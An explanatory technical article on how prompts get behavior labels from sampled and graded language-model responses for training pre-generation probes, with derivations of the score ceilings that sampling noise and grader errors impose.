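# Building behavior labels from sampled generations to train pre-generation probes

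## How a prompt gets a behavior label

A pre-generation probe is a small classifier or regressor that predicts what a language model will do with a prompt before the model starts its response. Many such probes predict whether the answer will be correct, and some predict whether the model will refuse. If a probe predicts a wrong answer, the system can decline, look up documents or hand the question to a larger model without first generating a response it would discard. Training a probe requires prompts paired with what the model did on each of them. To produce these pairs, the model has to respond to each prompt, often several times, and a grader has to mark the responses. The resulting labels are better read as estimates that depend on how the responses were sampled and graded than as facts about the prompts.

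### What the probe reads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and revises that list through a series of layers, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The list at a given token and layer is called a hidden state. The prompt-final hidden state is the one at the last prompt token, directly before the response. The model uses the last-layer version of this state to compute a probability for every possible first token of the response. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) reads these states during the single pass over the prompt, in a model with 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per state. A linear probe multiplies each number in a state by a learned weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a score. Training the probe does not change the language model.

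In a chat model, the last prompt token usually comes from the template that software wraps around the user's text. The template ends with markers that open the assistant's turn and, in some reasoning models, a marker that opens the model's thinking. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested each token position in this ending and kept the one that worked best on validation data.

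### From prompts to graded responses

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, ran about the simplest complete version of the pipeline. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, made one attempt at each of 444 programming tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, with at most 1,024 new tokens per attempt. Each task's unit tests then ran the code and checked its output. The 178 tasks whose code passed got the label 1 and the other 266 got 0. Di Cicco paired each label with the model's 2,560-number hidden state at the last prompt token, trained a linear probe on 80% of the tasks and tested it on the rest, over 50 random splits. On average, the probe scored a passing task above a failing one 88.1% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a predictor that used only prompt length.

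The choice of prompts determines how often the behavior occurs and what else correlates with it. Kazei tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions and counted 235 correct answers, 402 wrong answers and 147 refusals. All the refusals were on questions about events after the model's training cutoff. Nearly all of those questions name a year, so a probe trained to predict refusals could do fairly well by detecting dates. Kazei therefore also compares refusals with wrong answers among the post-cutoff questions alone.

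The decoding policy is the rule that turns the model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token. Sampling draws the next token at random after raising each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, and lower temperatures favor tokens that were already likely. The policy also includes a length limit, which matters because a response that stops before its final answer will usually count as wrong. Policies differ widely between studies. Kazei decoded greedily and stopped at 64 tokens, while Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B at temperature 1.0 with a limit of 131,072 tokens.

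The grader then decides whether each response shows the behavior. It may be a string match, a parser that extracts the final answer, a set of unit tests, another language model or a person. If each prompt has several responses, labeling also requires a rule for combining the verdicts into one label.

### The probability behind the label

Write π(r | x) for the chance that the decoding policy produces response r to prompt x, and G(x, r) for the grader's verdict: 1 if it finds the behavior, 0 if not. The behavior probability is

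p(x) = Σᵣ π(r | x) · G(x, r),

the chance that a response to x shows the behavior. Lugoloobi and colleagues define a model's success rate this way, with the answer parser written into the formula. The values can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show three programming problems on which a single sample from the early code model Codex passes the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

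A toy case shows how much goes into p(x). Take the question "What is the most populous nation in North America?" and suppose that the first token settles the answer, with these (invented) probabilities:

| Answer | Probability at temperature 1 |
|---|---|
| Canada | 0.28 |
| USA | 0.22 |
| United States | 0.20 |
| The United States | 0.18 |
| Mexico | 0.12 |

For the same model and question, p(x) changes with the grader and the decoding settings. It is 0.60 with a grader that accepts all three names for the right country and 0.22 with one that requires an exact match with "USA". With the lenient grader, p(x) falls to about 0.57 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.37 at temperature 0.2. Under greedy decoding it is 0, because the model always answers "Canada".

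A prompt's label can also depend on the model and the prompt's wording. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested two 12-billion-parameter models on the trivia test set TriviaQA. The models had the same architecture but different training data. One correctly answered 650 questions that the other missed, and the other correctly answered 826 that the first missed. They also asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. Their trained predictor gave the model an 18% chance of answering correctly, which rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. These are predictions, not measured success rates, but the change is in the expected direction.

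So p(x) depends on the model, the prompt's wording, the decoding policy and the grader. It also doesn't measure knowledge. In an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 could be right about 75% of the time by picking integers at random.

### Five rules for one label

Suppose we draw ten responses to the toy question at temperature 1. Three are "Canada", including the first, one is "Mexico", and two each are "USA", "United States" and "The United States". Six of the ten are correct. Let Zⱼ be the grader's verdict on the j-th response and aⱼ the answer that a parser extracts from it.

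| Rule | Label | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy label | G(x, greedy response) | 0 |
| One sampled response | Z₁ | 0 |
| Soft label (mean of N) | (Z₁ + … + Z_N) / N | 0.6 |
| Majority vote | 1 if the most frequent answer among a₁ … a_N is correct, else 0 | 1 |
| pass@K | 1 if at least one of Z₁ … Z_K is 1, else 0 | 1 |

Of the five labels, only the soft label estimates p(x) on its own scale. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) prove that the mean of the N grades is an unbiased estimate of the chance of a wrong answer, and that no other unbiased estimate from the same draws has lower variance. The proof assumes independent draws and a grader that makes no mistakes.

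*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed majority vote as a way to get better answers. Despite the name, an answer needs only a plurality to win. A correct answer with 40% of the draws wins if the other draws are spread across many wrong answers but loses if they all agree, so p(x) alone does not determine the result. The result also depends on the parser. In the toy case, the vote gives 1 only if the parser recognizes the three names as one answer. If it counts raw strings, "Canada" wins with three votes against two for each of the three names, and the label becomes 0. For arithmetic problems, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is", which mostly avoids this issue.

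pass@K asks whether the model can succeed at all in K tries, and it is a generous standard. With independent draws it comes out as 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p(x))ᴷ. For the three Codex problems and K = 10 that is practically 1, about 0.84 and about 0.05. A prompt that the model gets right one time in fifteen still earns a 1 about half the time. To estimate this probability from n samples of which c are correct, Chen and colleagues use 1 − C(n−c, K) / C(n, K), where C(n, K) counts the ways of choosing K items from n. This is the share of K-sized subsets with at least one success. With n = 10, c = 6 and K = 3 it gives 0.967. Plugging the observed rate of 0.6 into the first formula gives 0.936, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. They also found that the best temperature depends on K: for one of their smaller models it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, where variety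 among the samples pays off.

### When the greedy answer is the odd one out

A model's most likely answer can be wrong even when most of its answers are right. In the toy case, the correct answer has 0.60 of the probability, but this is split over three phrasings, each less likely than "Canada". *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this effect in multiple-choice tests and is the source of the question about North America. GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada", but when the correct option read "U.S. of A." it ranked "Canada" higher. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) formally defines the condition as a wrong string having more probability than the listed correct string, while the correct string and its synonyms together have more than the wrong concept.

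Holtzman and colleagues think the split does little harm when a model writes freely, since most of the probability still lies on valid answers. That holds for sampling. It fails for greedy decoding, which takes the top token at each step regardless of what the runners-up have in common. (The phrasings do have to part ways early. "United States" and "United States of America" begin with the same token and pool their probability there.)

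Miftakhova and Zaytsev extend the point to probe labels, noting that a greedy label can differ from the probability it replaces by nearly 1 in either direction. The model's top answer may be wrong while nearly everything else it would produce is a correct variant, or the top answer may be right while the remaining probability is spread over many different wrong answers. Running the greedy decoder again does not reduce this gap. A greedy label can therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves when people use it at temperature 1.

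Longer responses to the same prompt can differ in their reasoning as well as their phrasing. Wang and colleagues found that the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM solved 56.5% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K with greedy decoding and 74.4% by majority vote over 40 samples. At least 17.9% of the problems therefore get a different label depending on which of these two rules is used. PaLM is an old model and the gap may well be different for current ones, but nothing about the mechanism is specific to PaLM.

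### Scoring a probe against its labels

Four measures recur in this literature. Let q be the probe's output for a prompt and y the label.

- Cross-entropy is −[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)], averaged over prompts. It punishes confident mistakes severely, and it is the usual training loss for hard and soft labels alike.
- The Brier score is the average of (q − y)², so lower is better.
- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for guessing. It depends only on the order of the scores.
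- Spearman correlation compares two rankings, here the probe's outputs and the labels. It is 1 for identical order and near 0 for unrelated ones.

A probe that outputs exactly 0.6 for the toy prompt predicts p(x) correctly. Its squared error is 0 against the soft label, but 0.16 against the majority vote and 0.36 against the greedy label.

The label type also limits which measures apply. Lugoloobi and colleagues use Spearman correlation for success rates and AUROC for binary outcomes. AUROC requires two classes, so soft labels must be thresholded first. Kadavath and colleagues, who drew 30 samples per TriviaQA question, usually set the threshold at 0.5. On GSM8K they sometimes used 0.25, because their model solved few of those problems more than half the time. A threshold of 0.5 gives prompts with success rates of 0.6 and 0.95 the same label.

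A predictor can also rank prompts well while giving inaccurate probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor only on trivia, where it reached an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. On arithmetic, it ranked prompts better (AUROC 0.928), but its Brier score was worse (0.194). On LAMBADA, a word-prediction task, its Brier score was 0.431, while a constant guess of 0.5 never scores worse than 0.25.

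All of the model's responses to a prompt share one prompt-final hidden state, so their labels attach to the same vector. Under cross-entropy loss, ten training rows with that vector, six labeled 1 and four labeled 0, have the same effect on the probe as one row labeled 0.6 with ten times the weight. Rows from the same prompt have to stay together when the data is split into training and test sets, or the probe will be tested on vectors it was trained on.

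### Two ways for a label to be off

Sampling noise is the difference between a label and p(x) that arises because only some of the possible responses were sampled. Even when p(x) is 0.6, ten draws produce six successes only about a quarter of the time, and roughly one time in six they produce four or fewer. A single draw gives a label of 0 or 1. Since the prompt contains no information about which responses will be sampled, this noise limits the score any probe can reach. Drawing more responses per prompt reduces the noise.

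Separately, a grader can mark the behavior present when it is absent, at its false-accept rate, or absent when it is present, at its false-reject rate. Kazei had Qwen3-1.7B grade its own answers, then had a second grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search, grade all 784. The two graders agreed with a kappa of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give), and the second was consistently stricter. The rule for parsing answers can also affect results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), whose probe also reads the first few tokens of the response, normally uses the last final answer stated in a response. When the first stated answer was used instead, one predictor did poorly, but the main result held.

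Drawing more samples does not reduce this kind of error. If the grader for the toy question rejects "The United States", the estimate from ten thousand samples will be very close to 0.42 instead of 0.60.

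## The limit that random sampling sets on a probe's score

Even if the grader never makes a mistake, a probe that outputs exactly p(x) for every prompt will still miss many test labels when each label comes from one sampled response. For example, a prompt with p(x) = 0.6 gets the label 0 40% of the time. The best score any predictor can get from the prompt alone depends on how p(x) varies across the test prompts, so calculating it doesn't require training a probe.

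### The best scores against one sampled response

Let p be the behavior probability of a randomly chosen prompt, m the mean of p, and E an average over prompts.

For accuracy, the predictor has to commit to 0 or 1. Predicting 1 is right with probability p and predicting 0 is right with probability 1 − p. The best accuracy is therefore

E[max(p, 1 − p)].

The remainder, E[min(p, 1 − p)], is known as the Bayes error.

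For the Brier score, the expected squared error of an output q against a label that is 1 with probability p is

p(q − 1)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Choosing q = p removes the first term, and no choice of q affects the second, so the lowest possible Brier score is E[p(1 − p)].

AUROC takes more work because it compares pairs. Draw two prompts at random, with behavior probabilities p and p′, and sample one response to each. The pair counts only if one label is 1 and the other is 0. The first prompt is the positive one with probability p(1 − p′) and the second with probability p′(1 − p). These two numbers differ by p − p′, so the larger of them is half their sum plus half of |p − p′|. A predictor that ranks the prompt with the higher probability on top collects the larger one every time. The sum averages 2m(1 − m) over random pairs, and dividing by it gives

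best AUROC = 1/2 + E|p − p′| / (4m(1 − m)).

Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, derived the same result as an error rate for ranking. They identify E|p − p′| as Gini's mean difference, the measure of spread behind the Gini coefficient of income inequality. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, prove an equivalent formula. If every prompt has the same p, the best AUROC is 0.5. If every p is 0 or 1, the mean difference is 2m(1 − m) and the best AUROC is 1. (Clémençon and colleagues print this maximum as ½m(1 − m), in this notation, which looks like a slip.)

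A real probe will put some pairs of prompts in the wrong order. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives a formula by which each such pair lowers AUROC in proportion to |p − p′|. Swapping prompts at 0.50 and 0.55 lowers it a tenth as much as swapping prompts at 0.2 and 0.7.

### Worked cases

The beta distribution is a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(1, 1) spreads p evenly over that range. Beta(1/2, 1/2) concentrates prompts near 0 and 1, and Beta(10, 10) puts about two-thirds of them between 0.39 and 0.61. All three have m = 1/2.

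When p is uniform on [0, 1], max(p, 1 − p) is uniform on [0.5, 1] and averages 0.75. The mean of p(1 − p) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Two independent draws of p differ by 1/3 on average, so the best AUROC is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. When p follows Beta(1/2, 1/2), the mean of max(p, 1 − p) is 1/2 + 1/π, the mean of p(1 − p) is 1/8, and the best AUROC is 1/2 + 4/π².

| Best score against one sampled response | Even spread | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | Beta(10, 10) |
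|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.238 |
| AUROC | 0.833 | 0.905 | 0.62 |

van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, got matching numbers by simulation. He gave 100,000 imaginary patients a risk score and generated each patient's outcome from exactly that risk. With evenly spread risks, the perfect score had an AUROC of 0.83 and a Brier score of 0.17. With bell-shaped risks it had 0.67 and 0.23, and halving the range of those risks around 0.5 lowered the AUROC to 0.58. Medical researchers would usually describe 0.67 as poor to fair, although no better predictor exists in that population.

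The same ambiguity affects probes. An AUROC of 0.67 might come from a weak probe, or from a good probe tested on prompts where p is always close to 0.5. Filtering the test set can also change the AUROC. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a researcher keeps only the prompts below 0.2 or above 0.8, the ceiling rises from 0.83 to 0.93 with no change in the probe.

These ceilings are expected values, so a probe can exceed them by chance on a small test set. They also apply to a predictor that can compute any function of the prompt, so a linear probe reading one hidden state may have a lower limit.

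### Several samples per label

Averaging N responses per prompt gives a soft label equal to p plus sampling noise. For a given prompt the noise has mean 0 and variance p(1 − p)/N, so the variance of the labels across prompts is Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/N. The best predictor accounts for the Var(p) part and nothing else. The ceiling on R-squared, the share of label variance that a predictor explains, is therefore

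Var(p) / (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/N).

Statisticians call this ratio the reliability of the label. For a Beta(a, b) population it simplifies to N/(N + a + b).

| Samples per prompt | Even spread | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | Beta(10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

The last column shows the case to worry about, where most prompts have similar p. There is then little real variation for a probe to explain, and even 50 samples per prompt leave more than a quarter of the label variance as noise. For N = 1, the formula reduces to Var(p)/(m(1 − m)). In genetics, *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* uses this same formula to judge tests of disease risk.

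Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from GPT-OSS-20B and 50 from their smaller models. If p were evenly spread, the highest possible Spearman correlation would be about 0.85 with five samples and 0.98 with 50 (in this case, the square root of the R-squared ceiling). On a set of competition math problems, their probe's correlation with GPT-OSS-20B's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as they raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high. They suggest that success becomes harder to recover from the hidden states as the model reasons more. But more reasoning also raised the success rate. If that pushed many prompts close to p = 1, five samples would distinguish them poorly and the ceiling would have dropped too, so some of the decline may come from the labels rather than the hidden states.

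A ceiling cannot fully explain why the linear probe's AUROC on majority-vote labels fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. A small neural network reading the same states reached 0.76 at high effort. Because a ceiling applies to all predictors, the linear probe's 0.64 was well below it, unless the network's score was due to chance.

### AUROCs against different labels

The AUROC formula works for any 0-or-1 label if p is replaced by the chance that the label comes out as 1. With evenly spread p, a predictor that ranks prompts perfectly by p gets a different score for each way of making the label:

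| Label | Best AUROC, even spread |
|---|---|
| One sampled response | 0.833 |
| At least 3 of 5 responses show the behavior | 0.929 |
| At least 25 of 49 responses show the behavior | 0.990 |
| pass@5 | 0.929 |
| Whether p exceeds 0.5 | 1 |

When the threshold is half of an odd number N of responses, the ceiling is 1 − 1/(2(N + 2)). A difference between a score of 0.80 in one paper and 0.88 in another could therefore come entirely from a change of label. A greedy label has a ceiling of 1 in principle, because the prompt determines the label if decoding is exactly repeatable.

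Lugoloobi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.84 on greedy labels and 0.76 on majority votes of five for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and suggest that deterministic decoding makes the target less noisy. That is plausible, but the order reverses for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 0.68 on greedy labels and 0.85 on majority votes, so label noise can't be the only factor.

AUROCs and Spearman correlations can't be compared directly. With evenly spread p and one response per prompt, the ideal predictor has an AUROC of 0.83 and a Spearman correlation of 0.58 against the same labels. So their AUROCs, which mostly exceeded 0.7, and their Spearman correlations, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.64, don't support their conclusion that binary success is more predictable than the success rate. Comparing two probes requires scoring them on the same labels for the same prompts.

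### Estimating the ceiling for a real test set

Two responses per prompt are enough to estimate the best possible Brier score against single-response labels, even though p isn't known exactly for real prompts. That score is E[p(1 − p)]. Two independent responses get different grades with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the disagreement rate is an unbiased estimate of it. If the grades disagree on 20% of prompts, the best possible score is about 0.10. Subtracting E[p(1 − p)] from m(1 − m) gives Var(p), from which the R-squared ceiling can be calculated for any N.

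The ceilings on accuracy and AUROC are harder to estimate. Using soft labels in place of p in the formulas gives ceilings that are too high, because sampling noise makes the labels more spread out than p. With one response per prompt, every label is 0 or 1, so the estimated ceiling is a perfect score. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the estimated best accuracy is 0.80 with five samples per prompt and 0.77 with ten, when the true value is 0.75. The estimated best AUROC with ten samples is 0.86 instead of 0.83.

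*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proves that this bias in the estimated Bayes error vanishes as the number of labels per item grows. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) calls the general rate, roughly 1/√N, "quite slow", and shows that the bias shrinks faster for well-behaved distributions.

### Noise in training labels

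Noise in test labels lowers the measured score of every probe, including a perfect one. Adding test prompts makes the estimate of this lowered score more precise but doesn't correct it. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) argues that random variation in the reference labels biases AUROC estimates.

Sampling noise matters less in training labels than in test labels. The noise has mean 0 for every prompt, and a probe fits one set of weights to all the prompts together, so with enough prompts the errors largely cancel. A probe trained on one response per prompt can therefore approach the same weights as a probe trained on each prompt's true probability p.

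The algebra behind this is short. If Z₁, …, Z_N are a prompt's grades and ŷ is their mean, then the cross-entropy of an output q against the soft label is

−ŷ log q − (1 − ŷ) log(1 − q) = (1/N) Σⱼ [−Zⱼ log q − (1 − Zⱼ) log(1 − q)].

Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so averaging the loss over N hard labels gives the same result as computing it once on their average, ŷ. N hard-labeled copies of a prompt can therefore replace one soft-labeled row. With squared error, the two losses differ by ŷ(1 − ŷ), which has no effect on training because it does not depend on the probe's prediction q. Cross-entropy's linearity also means that its expected value against ŷ equals its value against p, whatever N is.

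The identity is about the loss, and training can still take a different route to the minimum. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares sampled hard labels with soft labels for items with several human annotations. With few annotations per item, training on the hard labels led to better predictions of the annotators' distribution. But the results depended on how often the labels changed. Drawing a new label every epoch (one pass through the data) gave a test loss of 0.503, and holding each draw fixed for 50 epochs gave 0.669. Such effects are more limited for a linear probe with cross-entropy loss, because the loss has no separate local minima where training could get stuck.

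### More prompts or more samples

Miftakhova and Zaytsev turn the averaging argument into a theorem. They consider a finite set F of candidate probes whose outputs stay between ε and 1 − ε, trained on M prompts with N independent responses each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained probe's expected cross-entropy exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

2D + 2 log((1 − ε)/ε) · √(log(2|F|/δ) / (2MN)).

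D is the largest gap, across all candidate probes, between a probe's average loss on the M training prompts and its average loss on all prompts, with the true p as the target in both. It comes from having seen only some of the prompts and does not depend on N. The second term comes from sampling noise and shrinks as 1/√(MN). The proof assumes finitely many probes with bounded outputs, mostly for convenience, so the constants shouldn't be taken literally for an ordinary linear probe.

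If the total number of responses is fixed at B = MN, the sampling term is the same however the budget is divided. Hoeffding's inequality, which Miftakhova and Zaytsev use for that term, also bounds D. That bound shrinks as 1/√M, which equals √(N/B), so a larger N loosens it. By this bound, the best policy is to sample one response for each of B prompts.

An upper bound alone doesn't establish that, since the true error could be far below it. A simpler problem has an exact answer. The variance of an estimate of m from M prompts with N responses each is

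(Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/N) / M.

When p is evenly spread, the numerator is 0.25 with one response per prompt and 0.10 with ten. Sampling ten responses per prompt therefore helps as much as using 2.5 times as many prompts with one response each, but it requires ten times as much generation. Even unlimited responses would help only as much as using three times as many prompts.

This changes if prompts are hard to obtain. Someone may have to write each one and supply a reference answer or unit tests, and a benchmark may have only a few hundred. If adding a prompt takes as much effort as sampling c extra responses, the same variance formula gives a best N of √(c · E[p(1 − p)]/Var(p)). When p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and c = 50, that is ten responses per prompt. If no more prompts are available, sampling more responses is the only way left to improve the labels.

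Miftakhova and Zaytsev sampled ten answers per question, although their theorem favors sampling one answer each for more questions. They used only the 10,570-question validation split of SQuAD, a question-answering dataset with over 100,000 questions, partly because sampling ten answers to every question in the full set would have taken too much compute. They trained on 8,456 questions, which required 84,560 answers. With the same number of answers, they could have covered about ten times as many questions at one answer each.

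The trade-off for test sets is similar if the aim is to find the better of two probes. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that with a large enough labeling budget, one noisy label on each of many items identifies the more accurate of two classifiers more reliably than majority votes on fewer items. Tripling the number of items improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √3, about 1.73, while a majority vote of three labels per item increases the expected gap between the classifiers by a factor of at most 1.5. They also checked nearly five billion smaller configurations numerically and found no exception. The result applies to accuracy, not AUROC, and it can fail when unlabeled items are expensive to collect. It also doesn't show how close either probe is to perfect. Measuring that requires several responses per prompt on at least a subset of the test set.

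### Whether the sample rate is the best estimate of p

Miftakhova and Zaytsev prove that the sample rate has minimum variance only among unbiased estimators. A slightly biased estimator can have lower expected squared error, which is variance plus squared bias.

The usual alternative is a beta-binomial estimate. With S successes in N responses, it is

(S + a) / (N + a + b),

as if the model had already produced a successes and b failures. With a = b = 1, six successes in ten become 7/12, or 0.58. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026), which estimates how reliably an agent's skills work, compares the two estimators at a fixed true probability. The shrunken estimate has lower squared error over a middle range, while the sample rate can win near 0 and 1. For N = 10 and a = b = 1, the middle range runs from about 0.14 to 0.86. For a prompt with p = 0 the sample rate is always exactly right, while the shrunken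 estimate is always 1/12.

If p really follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, shrinkage lowers the average squared error from E[p(1 − p)]/N to E[p(1 − p)]/(N + a + b). For evenly spread p, this is a reduction of 29% at N = 5, 17% at N = 10 and 4% at N = 50. A bad choice of a and b can increase the error instead. For example, if p follows Beta(0.2, 0.2), so that it is very close to 0 or 1 for most prompts, shrinkage with a = b = 1 raises the average squared error at N = 10 from 0.0071 to 0.0099. Fitting a and b to the data avoids most of this risk.

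Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning also have to estimate a prompt's success rate from a handful of responses. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) connects this problem to Stein's paradox, which says that for three or more normally distributed means, the plain averages always have a higher expected total squared error than a particular shrunken version of them, whatever the true means are. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) derives the best squared-error estimate as a weighted mix of a prompt's own average and the average over other prompts. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) directly compares the sample rate with a shrinkage estimator that also draws on earlier training steps, and finds that the shrinkage estimator has a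 lower error.

The sample rate is not the best estimate of p for a single prompt, but it is probably still a better training label than the shrunken estimate. When every prompt has the same N, shrinkage moves all the labels by the same fraction toward one common value. This keeps the prompts in the same order, so it adds no information about which are harder. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, a probe trained on these labels learns the shrunken values. With five responses and a = b = 1, the ideal output for a prompt with p = 0.95 would be 0.82. Training on many prompts already averages out the variance in the labels, but it cannot remove a bias they all share. Shrinkage is more useful for estimating p for one particular prompt, for instance to decide if it is hard enough to include in a dataset.

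### Greedy labels estimate something else

A greedy label has no sampling noise in the sense used here, and it can be a better rough estimate of p than a single sampled response. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the greedy response shows the behavior exactly when p exceeds 0.5. The average squared distance between the greedy label and p is then 1/12, which is half the distance for a single sampled response and the same as for the mean of two.

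Greedy labels, however, have a different kind of error. They assign 1 to every prompt with p = 0.6 and every prompt with p = 0.95. Adding prompts would average out sampling noise, but it reinforces this pattern, and a probe with unlimited training data would learn a step at p = 0.5. When the greedy response is an exception to what the model usually does, the label also falls on the wrong side of that step. A probe trained on greedy labels predicts whether the greedy response will show the behavior. That is the right target for a system that decodes greedily, where a soft label sampled at temperature 1 would estimate the wrong quantity.

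## What grader errors do to labels and scores

The calculations so far assume that the grader is always right. If it isn't, the harm depends mostly on whether its mistakes are spread evenly across prompts or concentrated on certain kinds.

### Errors that depend only on the true outcome

Let p now be the behavior probability under an error-free grader, and q the chance that the actual grader marks the behavior present. Suppose that the false-accept rate a and the false-reject rate b are the same for every prompt. The grader then marks the behavior present in a share (1 − b)p of responses where it really is present, and in a share a(1 − p) where it is not. Together,

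q = a + (1 − a − b)p.

Suppose a grader marks 5% of wrong answers as correct (a = 0.05) and 10% of correct answers as wrong (b = 0.10), and the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p = 0.8. The grader then marks a response as correct with probability q = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.73. A soft label from N responses varies around 0.73 with a standard deviation of √(0.73 × 0.27/N), which is 0.14 for ten responses and 0.07 for forty. Beyond about forty responses, the grader's bias of 0.07 is larger than the sampling noise, and further sampling brings the label closer to 0.73 rather than to the true value of 0.8.

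The same grader raises low probabilities. A prompt that the model never gets right has q = 0.05, and one that it always gets right has q = 0.90. The two errors cancel at p = a/(a + b), which is 1/3 here.

These grader errors leave the prompts in the same order. Two prompts that differ by 0.10 in p differ by 0.085 in q, so a probe trained on enough graded responses can still learn which prompts are harder. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this for a broad family of label errors, provided the labels retain some signal, which here means a + b < 1. If a + b = 1, the verdicts carry no information about the behavior, and above 1 the order reverses.

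Grader errors make the probe miscalibrated. A probe that fits the graded labels perfectly outputs q rather than p, so every cutoff on p has to be converted to the matching value of q. For example, p > 0.5 becomes q > 0.475. A system meant to answer only when p exceeds 0.9 needs a cutoff of 0.815. If it kept the cutoff at 0.9, it would never answer, because no prompt has a q above 0.90.

A linear probe's usual output curve doesn't quite match q, because it is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, while q levels off at 0.05 and 0.90. To handle this kind of mismatch, Menon and colleagues let the model rescale and shift the sigmoid. They tested whether ranking holds up under label errors in practice by randomly flipping training labels and scoring the trained model on clean test labels. On a spam-filtering dataset, flipping 20% of the positives and 40% of the negatives lowered AUROC only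 from 0.975 to 0.951.

### The measured AUROC

Errors in the test labels do more visible damage. Let α be the share of graded positives that are really negative, and β the share of graded negatives that are really positive. Draw one graded positive and one graded negative at random. With probability (1 − α)(1 − β) both grades are right, and the probe orders the pair correctly with probability A, its true AUROC. With probability αβ both grades are wrong, and it does so with probability 1 − A. If only one grade is wrong, the two responses have the same true outcome and the order is a coin toss. The terms add up to the formula that Menon and colleagues prove:

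measured AUROC = (1 − α − β)A + (α + β)/2.

So errors shrink the distance from 0.5 by the factor 1 − α − β. It is easy to confuse α and β with a and b, but they also depend on how common the behavior is. If half the responses are truly correct, the grader marks 47.5% correct, which gives α = 0.025/0.475 ≈ 0.053 and β = 0.05/0.525 ≈ 0.095. A true AUROC of 0.90 then measures 0.84. If the behavior is rare or very common, the same grader and the same true AUROC give a much lower figure:

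| Truly correct responses | α | β | Measured AUROC when the true value is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.333 | 0.012 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.053 | 0.095 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.006 | 0.486 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the grader wrongly rejects 9% of all responses and rightly rejects 9.5%. Nearly half of the "negatives" are therefore correct answers, even though the grader is right about 90% of the time.

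This grader's errors lower the best possible AUROC in the same way. With p spread evenly between 0 and 1 and one response per prompt, it falls from 0.833 to 0.784.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, reach an equivalent result for methods that score a model's uncertainty about its answer. They call AUROC under such errors "noisy but unbiased", which is misleading because their own derivation shows that the errors pull AUROC toward 0.5. On average, the errors do preserve the ranking of the methods. Two probes can therefore be compared fairly on the same flawed labels if the grader's mistakes, given the true outcome, are unrelated to either probe's scores.

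### Errors that depend on the prompt

Real graders tend to fail on particular questions. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* gives the general version of the formula, with error rates that belong to each prompt:

q(x) = a(x) + (1 − a(x) − b(x)) p(x).

The labels may no longer rank prompts correctly by difficulty. In the toy question about North America, the grader lowered the label from 0.60 to 0.42 by rejecting "The United States". A harder question with p = 0.50 and a complete answer list keeps its label of 0.50, so it now looks easier than the North America question.

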